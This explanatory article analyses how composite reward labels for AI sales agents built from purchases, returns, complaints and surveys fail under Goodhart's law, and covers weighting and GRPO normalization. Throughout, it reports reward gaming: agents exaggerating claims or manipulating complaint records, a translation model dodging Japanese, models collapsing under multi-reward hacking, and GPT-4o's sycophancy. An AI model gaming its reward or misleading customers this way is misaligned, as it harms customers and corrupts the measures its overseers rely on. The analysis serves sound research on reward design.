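# Goodhart failure of composite customer outcome labels built from purchases, returns, complaints and surveys

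## What a composite customer outcome label is and why firms blend signals

An AI sales agent is a program, usually a large language model connected to a shop's catalogue and order system, that talks with customers and tries to sell to them. Some agents work by chat on a retailer's site, others by telephone. A firm that runs one wants to know which conversations went well, and with thousands a day it needs a score for each. The obvious score is whether the customer bought something. A composite customer outcome label is a single score that combines several records, called components. To produce it, the firm waits some weeks, then looks up whether the customer bought, returned the goods, complained and answered a satisfaction survey.

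The score influences how the agent behaves. In reinforcement learning, each of the agent's many conversations is scored, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that replies like those in high-scoring conversations become more frequent. A/B selection doesn't change the model. The firm randomly assigns visitors to two versions of the agent, say with differently worded instructions, and keeps the version that scores better. The firm can also write the goal into the instructions, and a capable model will work out what would serve it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, trace persuasive behaviour to direct reward, plain instructions and examples in the text from which a model first learns. They add that click-through rates and similar feedback could quickly tune a model for persuasion,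 much as A/B tests already tune marketing slogans. Anything that selects behaviour in this way is called an optimiser, and none of these routes requires anyone to want to mislead a customer.

### Customer value and its proxies

Ideally, the firm would reward customer value, which is how much better or worse off the customer is because of the conversation. A customer who needed a firm mattress and got one has gained. So has a customer whom the agent talked out of buying a laptop too weak for her work, even though the shop sold nothing. Nobody can measure customer value directly, so the firm uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in.

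According to *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), most online retail platforms treat gross merchandise volume, the total value of what they sell, as the gold standard of success. But higher sales can come at the expense of customer value. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, studied how online retailers order the products on a page and found that cheaper products and products that suit buyers better gain more demand from a high position. Moving them up should therefore increase transactions and consumer welfare, but it may lower revenue. Firms may have to choose between the two, and some will prefer the revenue. The argument for a composite label applies to firms that have chosen customer value, or that at least expect unhappy customers to cost them money later.

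The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For sales agents, a Goodhart failure happens when optimising a proxy raises the proxy while customer value stops improving or gets worse. Gaming means raising the label in ways that do not raise customer value, intentionally or not. An agent is gaming its score if, for example, reinforcement learning has pushed it towards vague promises about battery life because those conversations ended in orders.

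Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms of Goodhart failure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They write G for the goal and M for the metric used as a proxy for it.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart failure. A shop tries fifty sales scripts for a week and keeps the one with the most purchases. That script is probably good and probably also lucky, so it will do less well next month than its score suggested. If the measure M equals the goal G plus noise, selecting for high M also selects for high noise, and this happens with any inexact measure. The harm depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model and concludes that normally distributed (bell-shaped) noise produces only a very weak effect. If huge errors are common enough (the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail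 than the goal has), a higher M goes with a lower G among the highest scorers.

In extremal Goodhart, the optimiser pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary orders, the customers with fuller baskets may be the ones the agent helped most. An agent trained on basket size may start to produce orders three times larger than any in the old records, from customers who have lost track of what they agreed to buy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change comes suddenly.

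Causal Goodhart comes from acting on a correlation as though it were a cause. For example, a shop notices that customers who save items to a wish list tend to be pleased with what they buy, so it has the agent fill a wish list for everyone. The lists grow but customers are no more pleased, because the correlation arose from certain customers already knowing what they wanted.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a salesperson who earns a commission on every order persuades customers to order today and cancel after payday. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An AI agent fits this pattern when its training reward leads it to pursue something other than what the firm wants. The four mechanisms often occur together, so a script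 that scores well by luck may also be misleading.

### A concrete label

A simple composite label for one conversation looks like this:

L = 1 × purchase − 1 × return − 2 × complaint + 0.5 × survey

Purchase, return and complaint are each 0 or 1. The survey runs from −1 (very dissatisfied) to 1 (very satisfied), and a missing survey counts as 0. The label counts only events that the firm records within H days of the conversation, a period called the observation window. The multipliers are the weights, which set how much of one signal offsets a unit of another. Here, one complaint cancels two purchases. These weights are made up for illustration and don't come from any firm. The function that turns the components into one number is called the aggregation rule. This example uses a weighted sum, but a firm could instead take the worst component, or give no credit to any conversation that ended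 in a complaint.

| What the customer did | Score on purchase alone | L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought, kept the product, gave the top survey score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Bought, kept the product, ignored the survey | 1 | 1 |
| Left without buying, ignored the survey | 0 | 0 |
| Bought, returned the product, ignored the survey | 1 | 0 |
| Bought, returned the product, complained, gave the lowest survey score | 1 | −2.5 |

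An agent scored only on purchases would get the same credit for the delighted customer in the first row as for the furious one in the last, but their L scores differ by four points.

### Why blending should help

Suppose an agent learns in training that it sells more headphones when it exaggerates how well they block noise. A purchase-only score rewards the exaggeration without any penalty. But some of the extra buyers wear the headphones on a train, hear everything, and return them. A few complain, and others give low survey scores. L includes all these signals, so the exaggeration raises one component and lowers three others. Blending also protects against other strategies. An agent that avoids returns by never recommending anything loses the purchases, and one that flatters customers to get better survey scores can gain at most half a point per conversation. On this argument, an agent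 can raise L by much only if it finds people products they are glad to have bought.

Blending signals can also reduce statistical error. If each of four components equalled customer value plus its own independent error of similar size, their average would have about half the error of any one of them (measured as a standard deviation), which would directly reduce regressional Goodhart. This depends on the errors being independent, because errors that the components share do not average out.

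Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, makes the general case for using several measures, since anything a score leaves out gets a weight of zero. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, science and art have no weight, and adding even a crude measure of them can be worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a score based only on purchases gives no weight to returns and complaints. Manheim also expects mixed measures to be harder to game, because they usually require different, conflicting behaviours. Overzealous selling, for example, is relatively easy to detect because it shows up in lower repeat sales or customer satisfaction.

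But he notes that extra measures do little if the same trick works on all of them. Testing pupils in more subjects, for example, does not help when the pupils cheat on tests. The complexity that hinders gaming also makes it harder for the designers to work out how somebody might game the score. Manheim and Garrabrant set out their theory for a single metric and remark that multiple metrics follow similar dynamics. L is a single metric anyway once the firm has added up its parts, so all four mechanisms apply to it. The case for blending is that L is a better proxy than purchases alone, by enough to matter under the pressure the firm intends to apply.

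That depends on four conditions:

- The harm has to reach some component. A customer who pays for a warranty that duplicates her legal rights, and never finds out, neither returns it nor complains.
- It has to arrive in time. A kettle that fails in its fourth month does not count against the agent if H is 60 days.
- The components that record the harm need enough weight. For a sale that should not have happened, the expected deductions must come to more than the one point that the purchase adds.
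- The agent must not control the record. If it also handles return requests and decides when to send the survey, it can reduce the number of recorded complaints without reducing the number of unhappy customers.

How closely a firm meets these conditions depends heavily on what it sells. A firm selling shoes with free returns seems likely to come close, since buyers notice a bad fit within a day and can send the pair back for free. A firm selling pensions seems unlikely to meet the first two conditions, because a buyer may need twenty years to learn that they chose the wrong product.

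### Marketplaces that rank on several outcomes

The best public examples of blending come from search ranking, where a marketplace decides which products to show first. The accommodation site Airbnb has published several. In *Multi-objective Learning to Rank by Model Distillation*, Airbnb engineers Tang, He and colleagues (2024) argue that a higher purchase rate is not enough, because cancellations, returns and customer service can wipe out the profit. The same reasoning applies to sales agents.

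*Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (Tan, Tang et al., 2023) describes Airbnb's Journey Ranker. One part of the system scores each listing by its chance of leading to an uncancelled booking. Other parts predict three bad outcomes: the host rejects the request, the host cancels, or the guest cancels. The final score is a weighted sum, with learned weights that vary with circumstances such as how soon the trip begins. The system is trained to rank an uncancelled booking first, then a click, then a listing that the guest saw and ignored, with cancelled and rejected bookings last. This ranking is stricter than L, which scores a sale that ends in a quiet return the same as no sale. In a live test, Journey Ranker raised the number of guests with an uncancelled booking by 0.61%. The paper suggests that the same design could include product returns, poor ratings and support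 tickets, which would bring it close to the composite label for a shop.

Tang and colleagues' later system treats bookings as the main objective and cancellations, rejections and the platform's long-term growth as secondary ones. Over three weeks of live testing, bookings rose by 0.37% and the secondary measures did not change noticeably. Tang and colleagues withhold the weights to protect business data, but they say that the objectives often conflict and that trying to reduce customer service inquiries may lower bookings.

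Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking*, measured that conflict directly. They trained a model on past bookings to predict which new ones would need help from customer support. Given one booking that led to a support case and one that did not, the model put them in the right order about 73% of the time. They then added a term to Airbnb's existing ranking score:

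new score = old score + α × log(1 − predicted probability of needing support)

Here α is a weight, and Airbnb tested different values of it on different groups of users. Higher values reduced both the number of bookings that needed support and the total number of bookings. At the value Airbnb launched, bookings that needed support fell by 3.7% with no harm to overall bookings.

These tests are decent evidence that a firm can reduce a bad outcome by predicting it and penalizing it in the score, at least over the length of an experiment. They are weaker evidence about gaming, because a ranking system only chooses what to show, while a conversational agent can also promise a guest a sea view or talk her out of complaining. The tests also measured success with the same kinds of counts that went into the score, so they don't show whether guests ended up better off.

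### What is public about sales agents

There is no known published account of a sales agent trained on purchases, returns, complaints and surveys together. This is weak evidence that no such agent exists. *A Survey on E-Commerce Learning to Rank* (2024) notes that commercial platforms keep their core ranking algorithms private, and they have the same reasons to keep a sales agent's reward private.

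The published work mostly optimizes for the sale. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trains a seller agent by reinforcement learning to bargain with fixed buyer agents. Surplus extraction, roughly how much of a deal's value the seller captures, was one of the quantities that rose during training. *AI-Salesman* (2025) covers telemarketing, and its best version learnt by reinforcement learning without first imitating examples.

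The most detailed account is *Selling in the Wild*, in which Tannenbaum (2026) tested an agent called Javo on 100 live websites. Part of Javo's training used 190,000 pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply came before progress towards a sale and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Returns, cancellations and complaints served only as guardrails, or limits that the field trial must not breach. Revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent. The return rate was 4.0% with Javo and 4.1% without it, and complaints per thousand visitors were 0.18 and 0.20 respectively. Tannenbaum runs the company that operates Javo and does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed, so these figures warrant some caution. They resemble an earlier result in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), where a chatbot that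 answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service. By Tannenbaum's account, return rates and ratings did not worsen in that study either.

So an agent can sell more without overselling. But Javo's developers tracked returns and complaints without including them in the training signal, so the agent gained nothing by changing those numbers, as it could if they were part of a composite label.

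## What each of the four signals records and misses

Each component of L starts as an entry in one of the firm's own systems. Checkout software stores a payment, a warehouse worker scans a returned parcel, a support worker opens a complaint, and a survey tool saves an answer. Almost every entry exists because a customer did something that took money, time or patience. A customer who does nothing after a purchase adds no further entry, however badly the purchase turned out, even if nobody at the firm interferes with the records.

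### Purchases

Firms record a purchase when the customer's payment goes through. They rarely lose track of incoming money, so purchases are probably the most complete of the four signals. A purchase shows that the customer was willing to pay that price at that moment, given what she believed about the product. An AI sales agent supplies many of those beliefs, and the record doesn't show whether they were true.

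The purchase record also doesn't show what customers would have done without the conversation. Customer value depends on what the conversation changed, and some customers would have bought the same thing anyway. When customers leave without buying, the firm can't tell someone the agent sensibly talked out of a weak laptop from someone who gave up because the agent kept misunderstanding them.

Some payments don't involve a new decision. For the *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024*, Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues (2025) asked UK consumers about problems with things they had bought, counting anything that caused stress, cost money or took up time. Of roughly 9,900 problems, 485 concerned subscriptions and similar services that renewed automatically. A firm that counts renewals as purchases will credit its agent with a purchase when a customer forgets to cancel.

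Purchases can overstate satisfaction because customers may later get refunds. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual measure of advertising success, the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, overlooks these refunds. They prefer the net conversion rate, which counts only purchases that aren't refunded. Their data from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, cover 41 million ad clicks, 3.7 million purchases and 2.0 million refunds. However, they deliberately included extra customers who often ask for refunds, so these totals don't show how common refunds are on Taobao.

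Products with higher purchase rates generally had lower refund rates, but refunds became more common again in the group with the highest purchase rates, above 80% of clicks. So purchases were a reasonable guide to satisfaction over most of the range and a worse one at the top. This looks a little like extremal Goodhart, although it's only a correlation, and products with such high purchase rates may be unusual in other ways.

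### Returns

A return requires the customer to send something back and the firm to accept it. The firm sets the deadline and decides who pays the postage and whether an opened box still qualifies, so the return rate depends on the policy as well as on the product.

Whether a customer returns a product she regrets buying depends partly on the return policy. If return postage on a £15 lamp costs £6, she would get back only £9, and she may decide that this isn't worth finding a box and walking to the post office. If collection from her door were free, she would probably return it. Food, downloads and plumbed-in appliances are rarely returned under any policy. Comparing two agents by their returns therefore only makes sense if they sell similar products under the same return policy.

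The UK survey gives a rough idea of how much dissatisfaction never leads to a refund. Consumers took action on 78% of their problems and asked for a full or partial refund in 34% of those cases, so about a quarter of all problems led to a refund request. That figure includes services, which can't be returned, so it is not a return rate for goods. Consumers got nothing in 15% of the cases where they requested a refund.

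Addario and colleagues found that problems with expensive products were less likely to have a positive resolution, such as the consumer receiving the refund, repair or replacement she had asked for. Resolutions were positive for 58% of problems with products costing up to £100 and 23% of problems with products costing more than £5,000. Refund records may therefore be least informative where customers have the most money at stake.

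Returns can also overstate harm. A customer who orders shoes in two sizes, planning to keep one pair, generates a return even though she is satisfied. Refunds on Taobao mostly came soon after payment, and Luo and colleagues got their best predictions when their system waited no more than about 15 minutes for an early refund. A customer who asks for a refund that quickly presumably hasn't received the product, so her request doesn't reflect its quality. She may have found a cheaper offer or had second thoughts about a pushy sales conversation. Customers with high refund rates also tended to ask sooner, which the researchers attribute either to immediate dissatisfaction or to automated return policies. A firm that gives all returns the same weight treats a wrong size as being as bad as a misleading sales pitch.

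### Complaints

Surveys disagree on whether only a minority of dissatisfied customers complain, as is usually assumed. Best and Andreasen's *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* reports a 1975 survey of American consumers, who voiced complaints about roughly one-third of the problems they noticed. Other surveys have found much higher shares. In FH Magazine's *Consumer Complaint Handling in America*, 69% of households with problems had complained about their most serious one. In the European Commission's *Consumer conditions survey* (2025), about 17% of respondents had experienced a problem and acted on it, while about 6% had experienced one and done nothing, so around three-quarters of those with a problem acted.

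These studies differ in country, decade and question, so they can't be used to tell whether people complain more than they did in 1975. People are presumably more willing to complain about their worst problem than about a typical one. The 78% in the UK survey covers any action, including asking a relative for help, withholding payment or posting a review. Consumers contacted the seller directly in 75% of the cases where they acted, or about 58% of all problems, so sellers didn't hear directly about roughly four in ten.

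The share of problems that consumers act on varies widely within a single survey, and this variation is more troubling for a composite label than the average. UK consumers acted on 91% of problems with furniture and appliances but only 41% of problems with books, magazines and stationery. They acted on 82% of problems with products bought from a retailer's own website and 48% of problems with products bought through social media (only 73 cases). Complaints about an agent could fall by half if it switched from selling sofas to selling notebooks, even if just as many customers had problems.

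People also stay silent for very different reasons, so silence alone doesn't show how much a problem mattered or whether it was resolved. When UK consumers took no action on a problem, the most common reason was that it wasn't serious enough (27%), and the median price of the products involved was £30. The next most common reason was that complaining seemed unlikely to work (21%), and the median price in those cases was £189. In another 11% of cases, the problem had gone away without any action.

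Addario and colleagues found that younger adults, people struggling financially and people with long-term health conditions were more likely both to have problems and to take no action on them. A firm that counts silent customers as satisfied will undercount harm to these groups in particular.

Customers often react when they notice overselling. UK consumers acted on 83% of problems that involved misleading information, but 37% of such problems ended in a positive resolution, compared with 54% of problems without misleading information. This helps the composite label somewhat, since misled customers often tell somebody. But a survey about problems can count only the problems that respondents know about. The CTSI, the UK's professional body for trading standards, regards the consumer losses in such surveys as an underestimate for this reason.

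Customers can also complain in places the firm doesn't monitor. In the UK, 14% of the consumers' actions included an online review and 5% included a dispute resolution service. Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025) reports that 43% of complaints on social media in the United States "vanish into the algorithmic ether", presumably meaning that the company never responds. The consultancy works on customer care, so it has some interest in the problem looking large. Even a complaint phoned in to the shop may not be recorded as one, because the person who answers might log a call about a broken hinge as a request for spare parts.

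### Surveys and ratings

A survey takes the customer a minute or two to answer. The firm chooses whom to ask, when, and with what wording, and each choice can change the result. A question asked right after the chat measures how pleasant the chat was, since the product hasn't arrived yet.

The share of consumers who report a problem seems to depend heavily on the survey's wording. About 23% of respondents in the European Commission survey reported a problem with a purchase, compared with 72% of UK consumers in the survey by Addario and colleagues and 77% of American customers in the one by Customer Care Measurement & Consulting. Much of the gap probably comes from what each survey counts as a problem, since shops in Britain and America are unlikely to be three times worse than those in the rest of Europe. The UK definition is broad and includes anything that took up the consumer's time.

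Customers' answers also depend on who can see them. Fradkin and colleagues found in 2017 that 20% of Airbnb guests who said privately that they would not recommend a host still gave that host a favourable public rating.

The larger problem is that most customers can ignore the question, which skews the average answer if satisfied and dissatisfied customers ignore it at different rates. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) suggests that they do, noting that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one.

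Dellarocas and Wood, in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, estimated the size of this effect on eBay. At the time, buyers and sellers could rate each other and see each other's ratings, so a buyer who left a negative rating risked getting one back. For 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002, they recorded whether each side left positive, neutral, negative or no feedback within 90 days, and who went first. They then built a statistical model of how traders with different experiences decide whether to leave feedback, and used it to infer which experiences were most likely to have produced the observed pattern.

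*Estimating trading risks through online feedback* (2008), a research summary from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, reports that in the most detailed version of the model, 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were neutral or mildly dissatisfied, and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. Yet 99% of the feedback on eBay was positive. If those figures apply to the same buyers, and if only satisfied buyers left praise, then satisfied buyers must have been about 26 times as likely to leave feedback as other buyers. More plausibly, some lukewarm buyers also posted praise, or kept quiet to avoid a fight.

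The estimates come from a model, not from asking the silent buyers, and they describe coin collectors more than twenty years ago. A private survey also removes the fear of retaliation, so its bias may be smaller, or may run the other way if angry customers are keen to vent. A firm can't know the direction of the bias without checking.

### Silence as a bad sign on eBay

Nosko and Tadelis turned silence into a measurement in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015). They also studied eBay, where they found that buyers complained much more often than they left negative ratings. The site's usual score for a seller, percent positive, leaves silent buyers out of the calculation. Nosko and Tadelis put them back in with a measure called effective percent positive:

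effective percent positive = positive ratings ÷ all transactions

Suppose two sellers each complete 100 sales. The first gets 60 positive ratings and 1 negative rating, and 39 buyers leave no rating. The second gets 90 positive ratings and 2 negative ratings, and 8 buyers leave no rating. The first seller looks slightly better on ratings alone, with 98.4% positive against 97.8%. Their effective scores, which are positive ratings as a share of all sales, are 60% and 90%. If unhappy buyers tend to stay silent, the second seller is probably the better one, despite having twice as many negative ratings.

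To test the measure, Nosko and Tadelis ran an experiment on eBay's search results. eBay showed a random group of shoppers results that gave more prominence to sellers with a high effective percent positive. These shoppers were more likely to buy on eBay again than shoppers who saw the ordinary results. This is better evidence than another set of ratings, because returning doesn't depend on shoppers' willingness to fill in a form. It is still a commercial outcome, though, and people may return for reasons other than a good purchase.

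Some excellent customers never answer surveys, so the result doesn't justify counting every unanswered survey against a firm's agent. The measure compares sellers and assumes that equally happy buyers are about equally likely to leave a rating, whichever seller they bought from. Sellers also couldn't see the score, so they had no reason to pester buyers for ratings, but an agent trained on the score would have one.

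### A missing record is not a zero

L gives a missing survey a score of 0, the same score it gives a customer who answered that she was neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. A missing complaint also scores 0, which means no deduction, as if the firm knew that the customer had nothing to complain about. Both scores rest on assumptions about what silent customers think.

The assumption can determine which agent scores higher. In an invented example, two versions of an agent each make 1,000 sales. After version A, 90 buyers give the top score of 1, 10 give the lowest score of −1, and 900 don't answer. After version B, 300 give the top score, 100 give the lowest, and 600 don't answer. Any firm that compares agents by survey has to choose an assumption of this kind.

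| How the firm treats silent buyers | Average for A | Average for B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves them out | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Scores them 0, as in L | 0.08 | 0.20 | B |
| Scores them −0.2, as mildly unhappy | −0.10 | 0.08 | B |
| Scores them 1, as satisfied | 0.98 | 0.80 | A |

The survey data cannot show which row is right. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Collecting more answers the same way does not help, because the same kinds of people stay silent. The firm would need to find out what some of the silent buyers thought, for example by telephoning a random sample of them.

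With complaints, the assumption affects how many points the agent loses for a bad sale. L deducts two points for a complaint, but only if the firm records it. If 58% of customers with a problem complain, as the UK figures for contacting the seller suggest, the average deduction for a bad sale is about 1.2 points, slightly more than the one point the agent earned for the purchase. With the same weights and the 1975 rate of one-third, the average deduction is about 0.7 points, so the agent still gains points overall from a bad sale unless returns and surveys make up the difference.

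Combining signals can also give the same number to customers with very different outcomes, as L does with a quiet return and no sale. Luo and colleagues tested the effect of merging outcomes by comparing two versions of a model. One directly predicted whether a click would lead to a purchase that the customer kept. The other predicted the purchase and the refund separately, then combined the predictions. The merged version overestimated the number of kept purchases by about 24%, the separate version by about 4%. The researchers attribute the larger error to merging, because it leaves the model unable to distinguish people who never bought from people who got their money back. The two versions ranked clicks from most to least promising almost equally well, so merging mainly affected the size of the estimates. Those sizes matter in a training signal because they determine how much one outcome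 offsets another.

The table below sets out the four signals as a typical online shop would collect them.

| Signal | Typical delay | Cost to the customer | Who controls the channel | Main omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | Minutes to a few days | The price | The firm, through its checkout | Whether the product suits the customer, and whether she would have bought it anyway |
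| Return | From minutes after payment to several weeks | Postage, effort and any fee | The firm, which sets the deadline and conditions | Regretted products that the customer keeps |
| Complaint | Whenever the customer notices a problem, which may be months later | Time, persistence and some unpleasantness | Mostly the firm, with some complaints going to review sites and dispute services | Customers who expect no result, complain elsewhere or never notice the harm |
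| Survey | Whenever the firm asks, often straight after the chat | A minute or two | The firm, which chooses the timing, wording and recipients | The opinions of everyone who doesn't answer |

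## How weights trade sales against harm

The weights in a weighted sum determine how much of one outcome offsets another. In L, one complaint cancels out two purchases, one return cancels out one purchase, and raising a customer's survey score from the lowest to the highest adds as much as one purchase.

Suppose the agent starts telling customers that the shop is about to run out of stock, and this produces three extra sales for every extra complaint. The label changes by

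3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = +1

so training will make the claim more common. If one of the three extra buyers returned the product, the agent would break even, and if two did, it would lose a point. In the original case the complaint arrived in time and the firm recorded it. The agent still gained, because the firm had priced complaints too low for this tactic.

The complaint weight also has to reflect how much customers gain or lose. If each of the three extra buyers is £5 better off and the customer who complained is £60 worse off, together they have lost £45, even though the label rose by a point. On these figures, a complaint should cancel twelve purchases. Any complaint weight above 3 would stop this particular tactic, but at a weight of 9, a tactic that brought ten sales per complaint would still raise the label, and customers would lose £10 overall for each complaint.

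The complaint weight should be even higher because some customers with problems don't complain. To deduct an average of 2 points from the agent's score for every customer with a problem, the firm needs a complaint weight of about 3.4 at the UK reporting rate of 58%, or 6 at the 1975 American rate of one-third. Because reporting rates also vary by product, a single weight will be too high for some products or too low for others.

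### Rare but severe harm

Suppose an agent sells more electric heaters by assuring customers that they are safe to use in a bathroom. The assurance adds one sale per hundred conversations, or 0.01 points per conversation. In one conversation out of 10,000 it leads to an injury and a complaint, which at a weight of 2 subtracts 0.0002 points per conversation. The gain is fifty times the loss, so the firm would need a weight of 100 on injuries for the tactic to break even.

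A large negative weight on a rare injury makes the label very noisy. If a purchase is worth 1 point and 10% of conversations end in one, the purchase component has a variance of 0.09. An injury worth −100 points that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000 adds a variance of about 1, which is over 90% of the label's total variance. By a common rule of thumb, each version in an A/B test needs about 16 × variance ÷ difference² conversations. To detect a difference of 0.01 points, the firm would need about 14,000 conversations per version with purchases alone and about 174,000 with injuries included.

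In a smaller test, chance would often determine which version scored higher. With 20,000 conversations per version, three injuries under one version and one under the other would shift the comparison by 0.01 points, as much as the whole sales effect. A low weight on injuries lets extra sales outweigh the harm, while a high weight lets random variation in injury counts obscure the other components. This is a reason to forbid the claim outright instead of relying on the weight to discourage it.

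### Nominal and effective weights

The multipliers in the formula for L are nominal weights. A component's effective weight depends on how much it contributes to differences in L between conversations, because the optimiser learns from those differences. A component that is nearly always zero therefore has little influence, whatever its multiplier. The table gives invented figures for one shop and treats the components as uncorrelated to keep the arithmetic simple.

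| Component | How often it occurs | Nominal weight | Share of the variance in L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | 10% of conversations | 1 | 75% |
| Return | 1% | −1 | 8% |
| Complaint | 0.2% | −2 | 7% |
| Survey | 5% answer, four-fifths of them with the top score and the rest with the lowest | 0.5 | 10% |

Complaints have the largest multiplier and the smallest share. An agent trained on this label would mostly learn to sell.

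*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each gets a score. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. If the score is a sum of uncorrelated rewards, then in large groups the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For the shop in the table, the correlation is 0.87 for purchases and 0.26 for complaints.

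The researchers saw the effect when they trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more, and ordinary GRPO sacrificed accuracy to raise them. One model from the Llama family avoided difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese at all. It paraphrased a sentence in simple English and scored 0.99 for readability.

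The remedy, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which gives the rewards roughly equal influence. With this change, the same Llama model improved slightly on both measures. A separate judge model that was not used in training rated its translations better than the untrained model's in 69% of comparisons, against 36% after ordinary GRPO.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes each reward separately, but for a different reason. Suppose a model writes two responses and can earn two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both. This brought modest gains on a task where a model learns to call external software correctly and in a required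 format. Across five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the right format 80.7% of the time instead of 76.3%.

### What normalization does to the exchange rates

Separate normalization changes the exchange rates that a firm chose deliberately. In the shop above, the standard deviation is 0.3 for purchases and about 0.045 for complaints. If the firm divides each by its own standard deviation and then weights them equally, one complaint cancels nearly seven purchases instead of two. If the complaint rate later falls from 0.2% to 0.05%, one complaint will cancel about thirteen purchases, even though the firm never decided that complaints were worse than before. GDPO lets the firm multiply the normalized components by its own weights, but the firm would have to recalculate those weights whenever the purchase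 or complaint rate changed to keep the exchange rate fixed.

Normalizing within small groups doesn't solve the problem of rare signals either. At a complaint rate of 0.2%, about 97% of groups of 16 conversations contain no complaint, so the complaint weight has no effect in those groups. A firm also can't put the same real customer through 16 conversations, so it would have to train the agent on simulated customers or compare batches of similar conversations.

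Changing a weight may do little even when the signal is common. Liu and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Staying under the limit was much easier than answering correctly. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

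In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that separate normalization can fail badly. They rewarded models for correct maths answers and for answers shorter than 200 tokens. A four-billion-parameter model trained on correctness alone solved 63% of test problems within four attempts. When trained on both rewards with MO-GRPO, it solved 22%, and its answers averaged nine tokens, which left room for little more than a guess.

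Lowering the weight on the second reward did not reliably prevent collapse. In another experiment, that reward went to any answer that was a negative number, right or wrong. At every weight tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, a smaller model ended up giving negative answers almost every time, though lower weights delayed this. On the larger model, a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse, so a firm can't assume that a weight it tested on one model will be safe on the next.

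Part of the explanation is that GRPO's division can erase a weight. When every response in a group gets the maths wrong, the scores differ only by the second reward. Scores of 0 or 0.1 become the same after the division as scores of 0 or 1. Something similar could happen with L in a group of conversations with customers who were never going to buy anything. Without purchases there are no returns, and if nobody complains, only the surveys differ. A survey weight of 0.5 then has the same effect as a weight of 50, and the agent learns only how to get better survey scores from those conversations.

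Li and colleagues deliberately chose second rewards that were easy to earn, and their tasks were in maths, which is very different from selling. How far their result applies to a sales agent depends on which component of the label the agent can change most easily.

### Adding a signal to GPT-4o

Adding a component to a label can dilute the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. Under MO-GRPO, when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is 1 ÷ √K, where K is the number of rewards. Adding a second reward to a single-reward label therefore lowers the first reward's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.71.

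OpenAI described a dilution of this general kind in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). That April, it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and reinforcing their doubts, anger and impulses. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

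OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the signals, and it changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. But the case is similar to that of a sales agent, because a thumbs-up is a one-question satisfaction survey. A firm that adds such a survey to a working label may weaken the signal that was keeping its agent honest. OpenAI's small A/B tests gave little warning, because the users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

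### Setting weights by hand

The simplest way to set weights is for managers to decide how many sales they would give up to prevent one complaint. This makes the trade-off explicit, so colleagues can challenge it, but it relies on a guess about what each signal means.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"*, used internal documents to trace how Facebook weighted reactions when it ranked posts in users' feeds. From 2017, a reaction such as "love" or "angry" counted five times as much as a like, on the theory that posts which provoke reactions keep people engaged. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

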